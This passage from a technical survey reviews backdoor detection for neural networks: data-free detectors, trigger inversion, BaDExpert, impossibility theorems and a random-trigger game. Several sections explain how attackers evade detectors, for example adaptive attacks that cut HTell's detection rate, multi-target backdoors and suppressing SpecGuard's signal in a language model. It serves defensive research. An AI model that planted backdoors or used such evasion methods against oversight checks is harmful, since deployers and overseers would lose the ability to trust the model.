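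Similar classes can cause the same pattern in a clean model. On CIFAR-10, the clean model assigned an unusually high probability of "cat" to the artificial dog and had an anomaly score of 0.96. One backdoored model scored 3.68, but another scored only 0.40 because the backdoor added a second favoured class, which made "cat" stand out less. Fu and colleagues therefore measure how far a score is from the typical value for clean models, in either direction.

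In tests on thousands of models across four datasets, with a separate threshold for each dataset and type of attack, FreeEagle caught 97% to 99% of models with patch triggers that work on every class, and 70% to 89% of models whose triggers work only on some. A real defender doesn't know the type of attack in advance. With one threshold for all the models, FreeEagle caught 65% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones, while Neural Cleanse caught 28% and wrongly flagged 5%. These thresholds were chosen using models known to be clean or backdoored. FreeEagle needs no images to inspect a model, but someone needs data to train the models used to set its threshold.

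*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of inversion. A search over all possible pixel values often ends in adversarial noise, which fools clean and backdoored models alike. DISTIL restricts the search with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. At each step, the suspect classifier steers the generator towards patterns that raise the probability of a possible target class relative to a possible source class. The method also adds fresh random noise to the classifier's input, because a planted trigger should still work when the noise changes, whereas a fragile adversarial pattern should not.

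The defender then adds the resulting pattern to held-out pictures of the source class. The pattern's score is the average probability of the target class minus the average probability of the source class, and the model's score is the highest score from any pair of classes. The search for the pattern can run without clean pictures, but the scoring uses them, even though the paper describes DISTIL as data-free.

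Mirzaei and colleagues report that DISTIL correctly classified 88.5% of models on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers to which they added 100 clean models. On classifiers from the TrojAI programme, its accuracy was 81.4%. They do not give a separate false positive rate, so the results are hard to use. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, an accuracy of 88.5% could mean that DISTIL detects 82% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, or that it detects 97% and wrongly flags 20%.

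There is good evidence that the image generator helps. When the researchers removed it and searched over pixels instead, average accuracy on TrojAI fell to about 66%. Removing only the added noise reduced accuracy to about 79%. A faster version, which tries just one source class for each target, scored about 77%, although the paper describes it as losing no accuracy. K-Arm, an older inversion method, did better than DISTIL on three of the six groups of TrojAI classifiers, scoring 90.0% against 82.9% on one of them. The triggers in these three groups were mostly patches, which suit the older search methods.

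### Probing the last layers with random numbers

HTell (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*) detects backdoors without searching for a trigger. It feeds random vectors directly into the head, the part of the network that turns a representation into class probabilities, and averages the probability of each class over all the vectors. If one class gets an unusually high average, HTell flags the model and identifies that class as the target.

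This can work because the network has to assign two kinds of input to the target class: genuine pictures of that class and anything with a trigger. Each training step on a triggered picture moves the target class's weights in the direction of that picture's representation. The class may end up covering a larger region of representation space, so more random vectors fall inside it.

Small changes in the weights can have a large effect. Suppose a head uses 512 activations, and the backdoor adds 0.01 to each of the target class's weights. If the random activations lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, the target class's output before conversion to probabilities rises by an average of 512 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2.56. This increase multiplies the class's odds against any other class by about 13.

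Yu and colleagues built a collection of more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, covering 21 attacks and 14 network designs. In the main test, on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and identified the right target class. It also flagged nine of the clean models (2.11%). Each inspection took about 13 milliseconds.

They also ran older detectors on a smaller part of the collection, after tuning each detector's threshold. One of these was BARBIE, a recent detector that also analyses the later layers without using data. The results were much worse than HTell's, and in FreeEagle's case much worse than in its own paper:

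| Detector | Who ran the test | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | What it needs besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Yu and colleagues | 53% to 61% on three datasets, all on a fourth | 13% to 18% on three datasets, none on a fourth | Clean pictures |
| FreeEagle | Fu and colleagues | 65% | 4% | Clean and backdoored models to set the threshold |
| FreeEagle | Yu and colleagues | 35% | 12.5% | Same |
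| BARBIE | Yu and colleagues | 88% | 59% | Models to set the threshold |
| DISTIL | Mirzaei and colleagues | 88.5% of all models classified correctly | Not reported separately | Clean pictures for the score, models for tuning |
| HTell | Yu and colleagues | 99% | 2% | Clean and backdoored models to set the threshold |

FreeEagle caught almost twice as many backdoored models in its designers' test as in a rival team's. HTell's figures come only from its own designers, so they may also drop when another team tests it.

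HTell also depends on its calibration. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the threshold and the type of random vector for each network design. On EfficientNet, HTell caught 96.8% of backdoored models with no false alarms when it used the right type of vector, but with the wrong type it caught 62.5% and flagged 10% of clean models. The researchers trained the test models themselves, with methods similar to those for the calibration models, whereas a platform receives models from strangers who may train them quite differently.

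Even a false positive rate of 2.11% is high for a platform that hosts uploaded models. If ten of 10,000 models have backdoors, HTell would flag about 211 clean models along with the ten. It takes 13 milliseconds per model, so it would still be a useful first check before a slower inspection.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, describe a closely related detector that uses no random vectors. It looks for unusual patterns in the weights and biases of the final layer. They report that it caught 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored models, with a false positive rate of 0.95%. Both methods rely on the backdoor leaving a trace near the output, and an attacker who knows this can prevent it. HTell's detection rate fell to between 5% and 54% against attacks designed with HTell in mind. Probing one block earlier in the network raised the rate to between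 69% and 92%.

### Attacks with several source and target classes

Most of these detectors look for one class that differs from the rest, so an attacker can make each target class less unusual by targeting many at once. In the road-sign experiments of Wang and colleagues, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. The searches still recovered the correct triggers, and every target class had a smaller mask than the clean classes, but there were too many small masks for any of them to count as an outlier.

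In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves each class to a different wrong class, so every class is a target. UMD, a 2023 method for attacks with arbitrary combinations of source and target classes, tries to identify all the source and target pairs together, without knowing the targets in advance. Evidence that is weak for each pair may be strong when the pairs are combined. In the comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues, UMD classified between 50% and 77% of BackdoorBench models correctly, depending on the attack and dataset. But most attacks in that collection have a single target, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how well UMD handles the attacks it was designed for.

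HTell has a variant for such attacks that compares the averages of all classes with those of known clean models, rather than looking for one high average. It detected 99% of 700 all-to-all models and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean models (about 4%). It can't identify the target classes, and it depends on clean reference models more directly than the main version does.

### Extracting the backdoor instead of the trigger

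A defender who wants to check inputs may not need the trigger itself. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) turn the suspect model into one that recognises only triggered inputs. They deliberately mislabel a small set of clean pictures and briefly train a copy of the model on them with a low learning rate. The copy, which they call the backdoor expert, quickly loses its ability to classify ordinary pictures but still responds to the trigger.

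They then train a second copy on the same clean pictures with correct labels. This copy stays accurate on ordinary pictures and loses part of the backdoor. When a new input x arrives, the suspect model first predicts a class y. The detector computes

(second copy's probability of y) / (backdoor expert's probability of y)

and rejects the input if the ratio is low. For example, suppose the suspect model reads a stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The second copy might give "speed limit" a probability of 0.10 and the backdoor expert 0.95, so the ratio is about 0.1. For a genuine speed-limit sign, the probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.02, and the ratio is about 49.

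Xie and colleagues justify this score with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, assuming that the second copy is well calibrated on clean data and the backdoor expert is well calibrated on triggered data. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so a class it gives a probability of 0.8 is correct about 80% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee calibration, and a defender without triggered examples can't check it for the backdoor expert.

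Perfect calibration would still not give the full likelihood ratio. By the rules of probability,

Pb(x, y) / P0(x, y) = [Pb(y | x) / P0(y | x)] × [Pb(x) / P0(x)].

The first factor compares how well the label fits the picture under each distribution, and it is the inverse of BaDExpert's score. The second is the likelihood ratio of the picture. BaDExpert omits this second factor, so its score is an approximation based on the model's output for an input, without accounting for how unusual the input is.

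The approximation can work very well. Against WaNet, whose warping doesn't fit the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse, BaDExpert had an AUROC of 0.997 on CIFAR-10 and caught more than 97% of triggered inputs with a false positive rate below 1%. The defender doesn't need data from Pb or any assumption about the form of the trigger, but does need correctly labelled clean pictures from P0 for both copies.

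### Small triggers in models that nobody attacked

Inversion can find a trigger that nobody planted. Suppose most photographs of one road sign come from a camera that prints the date in a corner. The network may learn to use the date, and pasting a date onto a stop sign would then make the network misclassify it. An attacker who added the dates on purpose could produce the same training set, and training could produce the same weights, in which case inspecting the weights could not show whether the trigger was planted.

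Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even unlimited evidence of the available kind wouldn't settle the question. The theorem for linear classifiers had the same problem. In deep networks, small changes that force a class in the absence of any attack are sometimes called natural triggers. (Fu and colleagues use the term differently, for ordinary features such as a meadow that an attacker chooses as the trigger.)

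Most of the measured evidence on natural triggers is indirect. In the backdoored face model with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse flagged the real target and 23 other classes that nobody had attacked. In another face model, it flagged one such class. They explain that these classes were more vulnerable, so a small change to the input was enough to make the model predict them. But both models contained a backdoor, and training it may have affected other classes too.

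In a better test, Yu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on clean models, and it wrongly flagged 18% of the CIFAR-10 models, 13% of the road-sign models and 16% of the Tiny ImageNet models. These false alarms may not all come from natural triggers, because the outlier rule can flag a class by chance when there are only ten masks to compare, and a search that stops too early can return misleading mask sizes. Even so, unusually small masks are common enough in clean models that one alone is weak evidence of tampering.

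Mirzaei and colleagues accept that clean models also learn shortcuts, but expect planted ones to work more reliably across different pictures. Their score measures this reliability. DISTIL's accuracy suggests they are right on average, but a strong natural shortcut could still score higher than a weak backdoor. They also warn that when models are trained to resist adversarial noise, a pixel search can recover patterns that fool a clean model more than a backdoored one.

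Even when a model has a backdoor, the search may recover a trigger quite different from the planted one. In one of the face models that Wang and colleagues tested, the planted trigger was a square of 3,481 pixels, while the recovered one had a size of 311 and appeared elsewhere in the picture. Removing the 30% of neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger reduced its success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3% of pictures. A defender who tested only the recovered trigger would have thought the repair had mostly succeeded.

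Retraining was more effective than removing neurons. Wang and colleagues pasted the recovered triggers onto clean pictures, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on the result. Afterwards, the planted triggers worked on at most 6.7% of pictures in each of the six models. In the four models with white squares, retraining on clean pictures alone left the success rate above 93%, so the recovered triggers must have captured an essential part of those backdoors. In the model with the 3,481-pixel square, clean pictures alone reduced the success rate to 10.9%, so the recovered trigger contributed much less.

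How much natural triggers matter depends on the defender's goal. A customer who needs a safe road-sign model has reason to repair any class that a small sticker can make the model predict, because an attacker could also exploit an accidental weakness. When Wang and colleagues repaired the classes that Neural Cleanse had wrongly flagged, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A platform deciding whether an uploader planted a backdoor needs evidence from outside the model, such as the training data or training records.

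## The case that no detector works against every attacker

Every detector described so far relies on some trace of the backdoor, such as a stretched covariance or an unusually small mask, and fails when an attack doesn't leave that trace. Pichler and colleagues proved that no detector can catch every attack, even if the defender knows the clean distribution exactly. Their proof relies on a strange kind of backdoor, so the theorem applies less directly to real attacks than its wording suggests.

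### Four levels of information

Pichler and colleagues ask whether a detector can tell that a model's training data contained backdoored examples. In their setup, a fair coin decides whether all N training examples come from the clean distribution P0 or the attacker replaces each one, with probability ε, by a draw from the backdoor distribution Pb. An example includes its label, so the attacker can change the picture, the label or both. The detector's risk r is its probability of giving the wrong answer, which is the average of its false positive rate and its miss rate. Guessing at random and always answering "clean" both have a risk of 50%.

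They define four types of detector, each with more information than the one before:

| Type | What the detector has | Closest real defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some clean samples | A customer who checks a downloaded model |
| 1 | The training set and some clean samples | A company that trains on third-party data and has checked some images by hand |
| 2 | The training set and the exact P0 | None |
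| 3 | The training set, the exact P0 and the exact Pb | None |

A detector with more information can always run the method of one with less. Type 1 can train a model on the data and run any Type 0 detector on it. Type 2 can draw its own clean samples from P0 and run any Type 1 detector, and Type 3 can ignore Pb and run any Type 2 detector. If Type 2 can't beat guessing, Types 0 and 1 can't either. The same holds for defenders with even less information. HTell, for example, has no samples, and Yu and colleagues assume that it has no access to the weights of the head it probes.

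### The limit for a fully informed detector

A Type 3 detector faces the problem that Neyman and Pearson solved, applied to a whole dataset. Its lowest possible risk depends on the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the earlier camera example, a bright patch appeared on 5% of clean signs and 76% of triggered ones. No other set of outcomes has a larger difference, so TV is 0.71.

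Pichler and colleagues show that, for every Type 3 detector,

r ≥ ½ − ½ × εN × TV(P0, Pb).

Here εN is the expected number of poisoned examples. To reduce the risk to 10%, εN times TV must be at least 0.8. That requires an average of at least 1.1 poisoned examples when TV is 0.71, and at least 80 when TV is 0.01. An attacker can therefore hide even from a fully informed defender by using very few poisoned examples, or examples that closely resemble clean data, though the network may then fail to learn the trigger.

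The true requirement can be much higher than this minimum. In a dataset of 10,000 signs from the camera example, the best test needs about 80 poisoned signs to reach a risk of 10%, because natural variation in the number of bright patches hides a smaller change.

An attacker who could choose any Pb that differs from P0 could trivially defeat detection by making Pb almost identical to P0. Pichler and colleagues therefore consider only pairs with a TV of at least 1 − β, where β is small. This condition makes detection easier. With β = 0.001 and a fully poisoned dataset, a Type 3 detector needs only one example to reach a risk of 0.05%.

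### The impossibility theorem

The main theorem concerns Type 2 detectors, which have access to P0 but not Pb. If the set of possible data points is infinite, then for every such detector, some pairs of distributions bring its risk arbitrarily close to 50%. This holds for a training set of any finite size, even though the two distributions barely overlap.

The proof works like the birthday problem, in which a small group of people probably has no shared birthday. Suppose there are a billion possible pictures, all equally likely under P0. The attacker secretly draws a list of a million of them at random, and under Pb, every picture comes from this list. Since the list covers only a thousandth of all pictures, the total variation distance (TV) between P0 and Pb is at least 0.999.

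Now suppose that all 100 training pictures come from the list. The chance that any picture appears twice is about 0.5%. Without a repeat, the dataset is 100 random pictures, with exactly the same distribution as a clean dataset. A detector that doesn't know the list must therefore raise an alarm about equally often in both cases. By the formula in the proof, its average risk over all possible lists is at least 49.5%, so at least one list gives it a risk that high.

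A Type 3 detector could do the same task easily because it has the list. A clean dataset of 100 pictures contains 0.1 pictures from the list on average, while the poisoned one contains 100.

With a longer list, repeats become rarer. If the set of possible pictures is infinite, the list can be as long as the attacker likes, and the detector's risk approaches 50%. If there are K possible data points, the same argument gives a minimum size for the training set:

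N ≥ −L/2 + √(L²/4 + (βK − 1)L), where L = ln(1/(2r)).

For large K, this is close to √(βKL). Pichler and colleagues evaluated the formula for a risk of 10% and β = 0.001:

| Dataset | Possible data points, K | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| LISA (US road signs) | 256^307,200 | 10^369,904 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256^3,072 | 10^3,697 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256^784 | 10^942 |
| Adult (a table of personal data) | 10^21.86 | 10^9 |
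| Heart Disease (a table of medical data) | 10^13.51 | 10^5 |
| Iris (a table of flower measurements) | 10^6.35 | 10 |

They round down to a power of ten, and for Iris the formula gives about 59 before rounding. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, falls short by thousands of orders of magnitude.

These values of K include every combination of pixel values, nearly all of which are noise that no camera would produce. Counting only realistic photographs would lower the requirement but probably not enough to matter. If there were only 10^30 equally likely photographs, a defender would still need about 40 trillion of them.

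Neither the poisoned fraction nor the number of clean samples appears in the formula. Collecting more clean data can't help, because a Type 2 detector is already given the exact P0.

Pichler and colleagues extend the result to checking individual inputs. Suppose a detector must distinguish a clean input to a clean model from a triggered input to a backdoored one, and the two cases are equally likely. If there are infinitely many possible data points, the detector's worst-case risk is again 50%.

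### A backdoor that does nothing

The poisoned dataset in the proof is harmless. Its pictures come from the clean distribution with their usual labels, and repeats are rare, so a network trained on it is almost certainly clean. There is no trigger in the usual sense and no hidden behaviour, so a detector that misses this "backdoor" misses nothing dangerous. The theorem requires Pb to differ from P0 but does not require the attack to work.

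The assumption that all pictures are equally likely matters less, because the same construction works for any clean distribution spread over enough pictures, including the Gaussian model. An attacker can always draw a long list of ordinary examples from such a distribution.

Pichler and colleagues give a small example of a harmful attack. Two classes of points form bell-shaped clouds in the plane. The detector projects the points onto a single fixed direction and uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the distribution of the projections with the expected distribution. The attacker knows the direction and changes half of the 150 training points, including their labels, without changing the distribution of the projections. The classifier's decision boundary moves, but the test gives a p-value of 0.24, so the detector does not flag the attack.

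Checking the perpendicular direction would have exposed the attack, because the poisoned points lie about seven standard deviations from the clean ones there. In two dimensions, a defender with enough data could compare the whole distribution with P0 and detect any such attack. In 512 dimensions, a defender can't check everything with a realistic amount of data, so any practical detector has to concentrate on some kinds of change. The example shows how an attacker can exploit a detector's choice of what to check, but it doesn't prove that every detector misses some harmful attack.

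### When clean data are enough

If the number of possible data points is small, universal detection becomes possible. Pichler and colleagues describe a detector that counts how often each possible point occurs and raises an alarm when the observed frequencies are too far from P0. It achieves a risk of r whenever

r > 2K exp(−2Nε²(1 − β)²/K²).

The camera example has three kinds of sign, so K = 3. If the attacker poisons 5% of the data and TV is at least 0.71, about 14,600 signs are enough to guarantee a risk of 10% against every such attack. Running the detector doesn't require knowing which kind of sign the trigger favours, but setting its threshold does require knowing the poisoned fraction ε.

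This guarantee weakens quickly as K grows. For Iris with 5% poisoning, it requires more than 10^16 flowers, while the impossibility theorem gives a minimum of only 59. Neither theorem settles whether universal detection is possible between those numbers, so the 59 flowers listed in the table above are necessary but may not be enough.

Restricting the attacks can also make clean data sufficient. Suppose clean representations are Gaussian and every possible trigger adds the same known vector. An estimate of P0 then also gives an estimate of Pb, so with enough clean samples a Type 1 detector performs almost as well as a Type 3 detector.

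Pichler and colleagues connect this to the theory of out-of-distribution detection. A problem is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm with enough samples can get as close as desired to the best possible error, and the same number of samples is enough for every allowed case. They prove that out-of-distribution detection is PAC-learnable for a family of distribution pairs exactly when a Type 1 detector with enough clean samples can match any Type 3 detector to within any chosen margin. For such families, a detector with enough clean samples can perform almost as well without knowing Pb.

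The equivalence doesn't identify which families are learnable, and the definition of learnability already requires almost what the equivalence concludes. It is still useful because it turns a question about backdoors into one that other researchers study. It also confirms that the family in the impossibility theorem is not learnable, since Type 3 detectors can succeed there while Type 2 detectors fail.

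### Planted and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem, and its examples involve triggers that work. The paper points out that robust statistics can separate poisoned from clean data only by assuming something about the clean data, for example that they are Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of how natural photographs vary.

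In one example, they added computer-generated hats to some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. A dataset that happened to contain more real photographs of cats with hats would have the same effect. In another example, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball".

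In the hat example, even the entire training set may not show whether someone planted the feature. This extends the identification problem from the previous section.

This argument depends on the defender not knowing P0. A defender who knew that hats appear in 0.1% of cat photographs would be suspicious if they appeared in 5%. A large enough trusted sample would show the normal rate, but only if the defender thought to count hats. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against a defender who has only the suspect dataset. Pichler and colleagues allow the defender to know P0 exactly, but the backdoor in their proof does no harm. Neither work proves that a defender who knows P0 must miss a harmful backdoor.

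The hats also show why it is risky to expect triggers to look artificial. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), defences that look for local or low-level anomalies often fail against triggers made of natural attributes, such as accessories or background objects.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues choose one that is tied to the attack's success. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is anything that is either present in an image or absent, such as ears, sky or a sticker. Let g(k) be the average output of the model on images with the feature when the training set contains exactly k such images, leaving out the image under test. The output here is the margin, meaning the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class.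 The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more training image with the feature raises the margin.

For example, suppose the margin on stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" is −4 when the training set has no stickered images and +6 when it has 500. Each stickered image adds 0.02 on average. If 500 cloudy images raise the margin on other cloudy images from 5 to 6, each adds only 0.002 on average.

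An attack succeeds only if g rises a lot between 0 and the number of poisoned images, so the trigger's strength must be high somewhere in that range. If a natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to look for the weaker of the two.

Measuring strength takes a lot of computation. For each attack, it required training 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 to estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the margin on every other image. The detector then searches for a group of images that raise one another's margins much more than the rest of the dataset does. If the strength assumption holds strongly enough and the estimates are accurate, the group with the highest total is exactly the set of poisoned images.

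Finding that group exactly is too slow, and the defender doesn't know its size. The detector therefore starts with random groups of several sizes, swaps images in and out while the total improves, and repeats this 1,000 times for each size. Images that often end up in the final groups get high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring 10% of images and retrains the network.

Khaddaj and colleagues first checked the assumption, using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. In seven of eight settings, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the remaining setting, where 5% of the images were poisoned, the AUROC was only 0.61. Half of the dataset already contained enough poisoned images for the networks to learn the trigger fully, so adding more had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Training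 on random 30% subsets raised the AUROC to 0.99. A real defender wouldn't know which images were poisoned and so couldn't use this check to choose the subset size.

The search was less accurate than the estimates it used, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96, but removing the highest-scoring images worked in all eight settings. These are the accuracies on triggered images after retraining in four of them:

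| Attack | No defence | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9% | 20.2% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poisoned | 10.7% | Not reported | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% poisoned | 41.9% | 51.2% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, simpler attack, 10% poisoned | 52.1% | 52.3% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

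After the defence, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images in every setting. The defence also lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points, partly because the defender discards so many clean images. When 1.5% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 removed images are clean.

Inverse self-paced learning, an older method, did slightly better in six of the eight settings. It assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attack with correct labels can violate this assumption, since a correctly labelled picture of a cat can still help a network recognise cats. The method did worst on the simpler attack with correct labels, which is consistent with their point.

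SPECTRE fails in the first row, but Hayase and colleagues reported near-perfect results for it on the same dataset. The two groups used different attacks and networks, so a method's assumptions can evidently hold in one group's tests but not in another's.

### Which attacks each method can detect

The impossibility theorem covers all pairs P0 and Pb that overlap little. A detector can avoid it by working only for some of these pairs, and every method in the earlier sections does so. Some of the restrictions concern the clean data and some concern the attack:

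| Method | Assumption about clean data or clean models | Assumption about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk Mahalanobis score (Xian and colleagues) | A single mean and covariance describe all classes well enough | Triggered representations lie unusually far from the mean |
| TED++ (Le and colleagues) | A few examples show how thick each class's cloud is | Triggered inputs follow an unusual path through the layers |
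| Spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues) | The variance is limited in every direction | The poison shares a large shift, and the defender has an upper limit on its amount |
| SPECTRE (Hayase and colleagues) | Representations are roughly Gaussian after projection | There is one target class, and most of its images are clean |
| SCAn (Tang and colleagues) | Every class varies in the same way | Most classes are clean, and poisoned images form a separate group |
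| Clean-reference residuals (Yang and colleagues) | Thirty clean images per class account for most ordinary variation | There is one target class, and the poison shares a shift |
| Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues) | Forcing a clean class takes a large change | A small change works on all source classes, and there are few targets |
| FreeEagle (Fu and colleagues) | Clean models have a typical level of bias between classes | The later layers favour the target class even without a trigger |
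| DISTIL (Mirzaei and colleagues) | Natural shortcuts are less reliable than planted ones | The trigger still works when noise changes |
| HTell (Yu and colleagues) | Clean models divide random vectors fairly evenly between classes | The backdoor enlarges the target class's region |
| BaDExpert (Xie and colleagues) | Brief training on wrong labels destroys ordinary skills | The backdoor survives that training |
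| Strongest feature (Khaddaj and colleagues) | No natural feature of the same size is as strong | The trigger is strong at the subset size used |

A defender could run several detectors and raise an alarm if any of them does. This covers more attacks but still not all of them, and it produces more false alarms. Five independent detectors with a false positive rate of 1% each would together flag 4.9% of clean items.

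High scores in experiments don't contradict the theorem, because experiments cover only a small part of the family it describes. Xian and colleagues tested 14 attacks, a large number for this field, but all of them had already been published. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, so the clean distributions were often the same too.

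### Restrictions that an attacker pays to escape

Some restrictions on the attacker are much safer to rely on than others. An attacker who learns that a detector looks for small stickers can easily use a large, faint pattern instead. But to escape a detector that responds to the backdoor's effect on the model, the attacker may have to weaken the backdoor.

*SpecGuard* tests this trade-off directly. The detector measures how often a large language model accepts text proposed by a small draft model, because a trigger makes the large model reject more of it. The researchers simulated attackers who suppressed this signal by training the backdoor to keep the acceptance rate normal. Without suppression, the backdoor always worked and the detector had an AUROC of 0.953. Mild suppression left the backdoor fully effective and lowered the AUROC only to 0.920. Strong suppression raised the acceptance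 rate on triggered inputs to 0.618, close to the clean average of 0.657, but the backdoor then worked only 1% of the time. Attackers who knew the draft model could weaken the signal further, but they still lost much of the backdoor's effect.

This evidence covers only one detector and the attackers its designers tried, and a cleverer attacker might find a better compromise. But it shows why the harmless backdoor in the impossibility proof is a poor guide to real attacks. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) limits its claim to attacks that work. Its test looks for violations of exchangeability, the property that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint probability. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues similarly include only attacks that succeed on more than 80% of triggered inputs.

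Other work states the restriction as a mathematical condition and proves that detection succeeds whenever that condition holds. *RPP* (2026) guarantees detection of a poisoned sample if the model's predictions under random noise meet a condition that depends on the trigger. The defender can say exactly which attacks this guarantee covers. But Pichler and colleagues object that earlier guarantees based on added noise applied only to very small, faint triggers, which a capable attacker has no reason to use.

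Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers only attacks in which the rule that decides what counts as a trigger enters training solely through the labels of the poisoned examples. The network has to learn the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples, both with and without the trigger, can run the same training procedure and learn the rule equally well.

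Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender has labelled triggered examples, which the defenders in the earlier sections lack. Within this family of attacks, learning from such examples is no harder than planting the backdoor, so the defender's main obstacle is obtaining them.

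## Whether a secret random trigger or a computational limit changes the answer

Pichler and colleagues proved that no detector works against every attacker when the attacker chooses the whole backdoor distribution and the detector has unlimited computing power. Other researchers have changed each condition. If the trigger is chosen at random rather than by the attacker, detection becomes possible for models that are simple enough. Requiring the detector to finish in a reasonable time makes detection harder, and impossible for some models even with access to every weight.

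### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the task of checking inputs while a model is in use. They describe it as a game between an attacker and a defender. A model is a function that answers 0 or 1 to every input, and the trigger is one complete input, unlike a sticker that works on many pictures. The game has four steps:

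1. The attacker, who knows how the detector works, chooses the distribution of inputs, P0, and an original function f from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance draws the trigger, x*, from P0.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but it may differ from f on at most a share q of all inputs.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender has to decide which it is.

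For example, f might be a clean face-recognition system that opens a door for staff. The attacker is given a randomly chosen stranger and has to alter the system to admit this person while treating almost everyone else as before.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw any number of clean inputs from P0, but the only labels available are the function's own answers, which can't be trusted. Because x* also comes from P0, a detector that looked only at the input would do no better than chance, so it has to examine how the function handles that input.

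It matters that the attacker picks a function before the trigger is drawn. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one of them. The attacker picks the function that answers 1 on input 17, and input 402 is then drawn at random as the trigger. Only the function that answers 1 on input 402 changes the answer there, so the attacker has to use that function for the backdoor. A defender who flags every input with the answer 1 wins 99.9% of the time.

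If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, f could output 1 only on 402, and f* could output 1 only on some other random input. In effect, the attacker would have removed an existing backdoor instead of inserting a new one. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, along with an input on which it almost always outputs 0, so the defender could only guess.

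### How complex the models may be

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning depends almost entirely on q and on the complexity of the class of functions. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, V, measures this complexity. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

A linear classifier in the plane answers 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other. Three points in a triangle have eight possible combinations of answers, and lines can produce all eight. For any four points, at least one combination is impossible, so V is 3. For example, if the four points are the corners of a square, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other.

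Christiano and colleagues prove that the best detector's guaranteed probability of winning lies between

1 − 15Vq and 1 − ½(V − 1)q,

except that it never falls below one half, since the defender can always guess. For the straight-line classifiers and a q of 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is between 99.55% and 99.99%.

The detector behind the lower figure learns a replacement for the function it was given. In this example, it draws 2,000 random inputs with the function's answers and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. A sample of this size has at most a 20% chance of including an input that the attacker altered, but is large enough for a known learning method to predict an unaltered function with an error rate of about 0.15%. The detector repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer. This works because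 an attacker who has to use a simple function and may alter very few inputs ends up with an unusual function, and a more typical function that fits the same samples is unlikely to give the same altered answers.

The upper figure comes from a case in which the defender can't learn anything useful. Suppose a class can produce every combination of answers on 11 inputs. One input makes up 90% of the data, and the other ten make up 1% each. The original function gives random answers on the ten rare inputs, and the backdoored function reverses one of those answers. Random answers with one reversed still look random, so the defender must guess on every rare input. The defender wins 95% of the time, which matches the formula for V = 11 and q = 1%.

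A random trigger does not by itself make detection possible. A deep network with millions of weights can have a VC dimension, V, in the millions. If V is a million, an attacker who may change the network's answers on slightly more than one input in a million can reduce the best detector to guessing. If the class contains every possible function, V equals the number of possible inputs, and changing a single answer can be enough to defeat detection.

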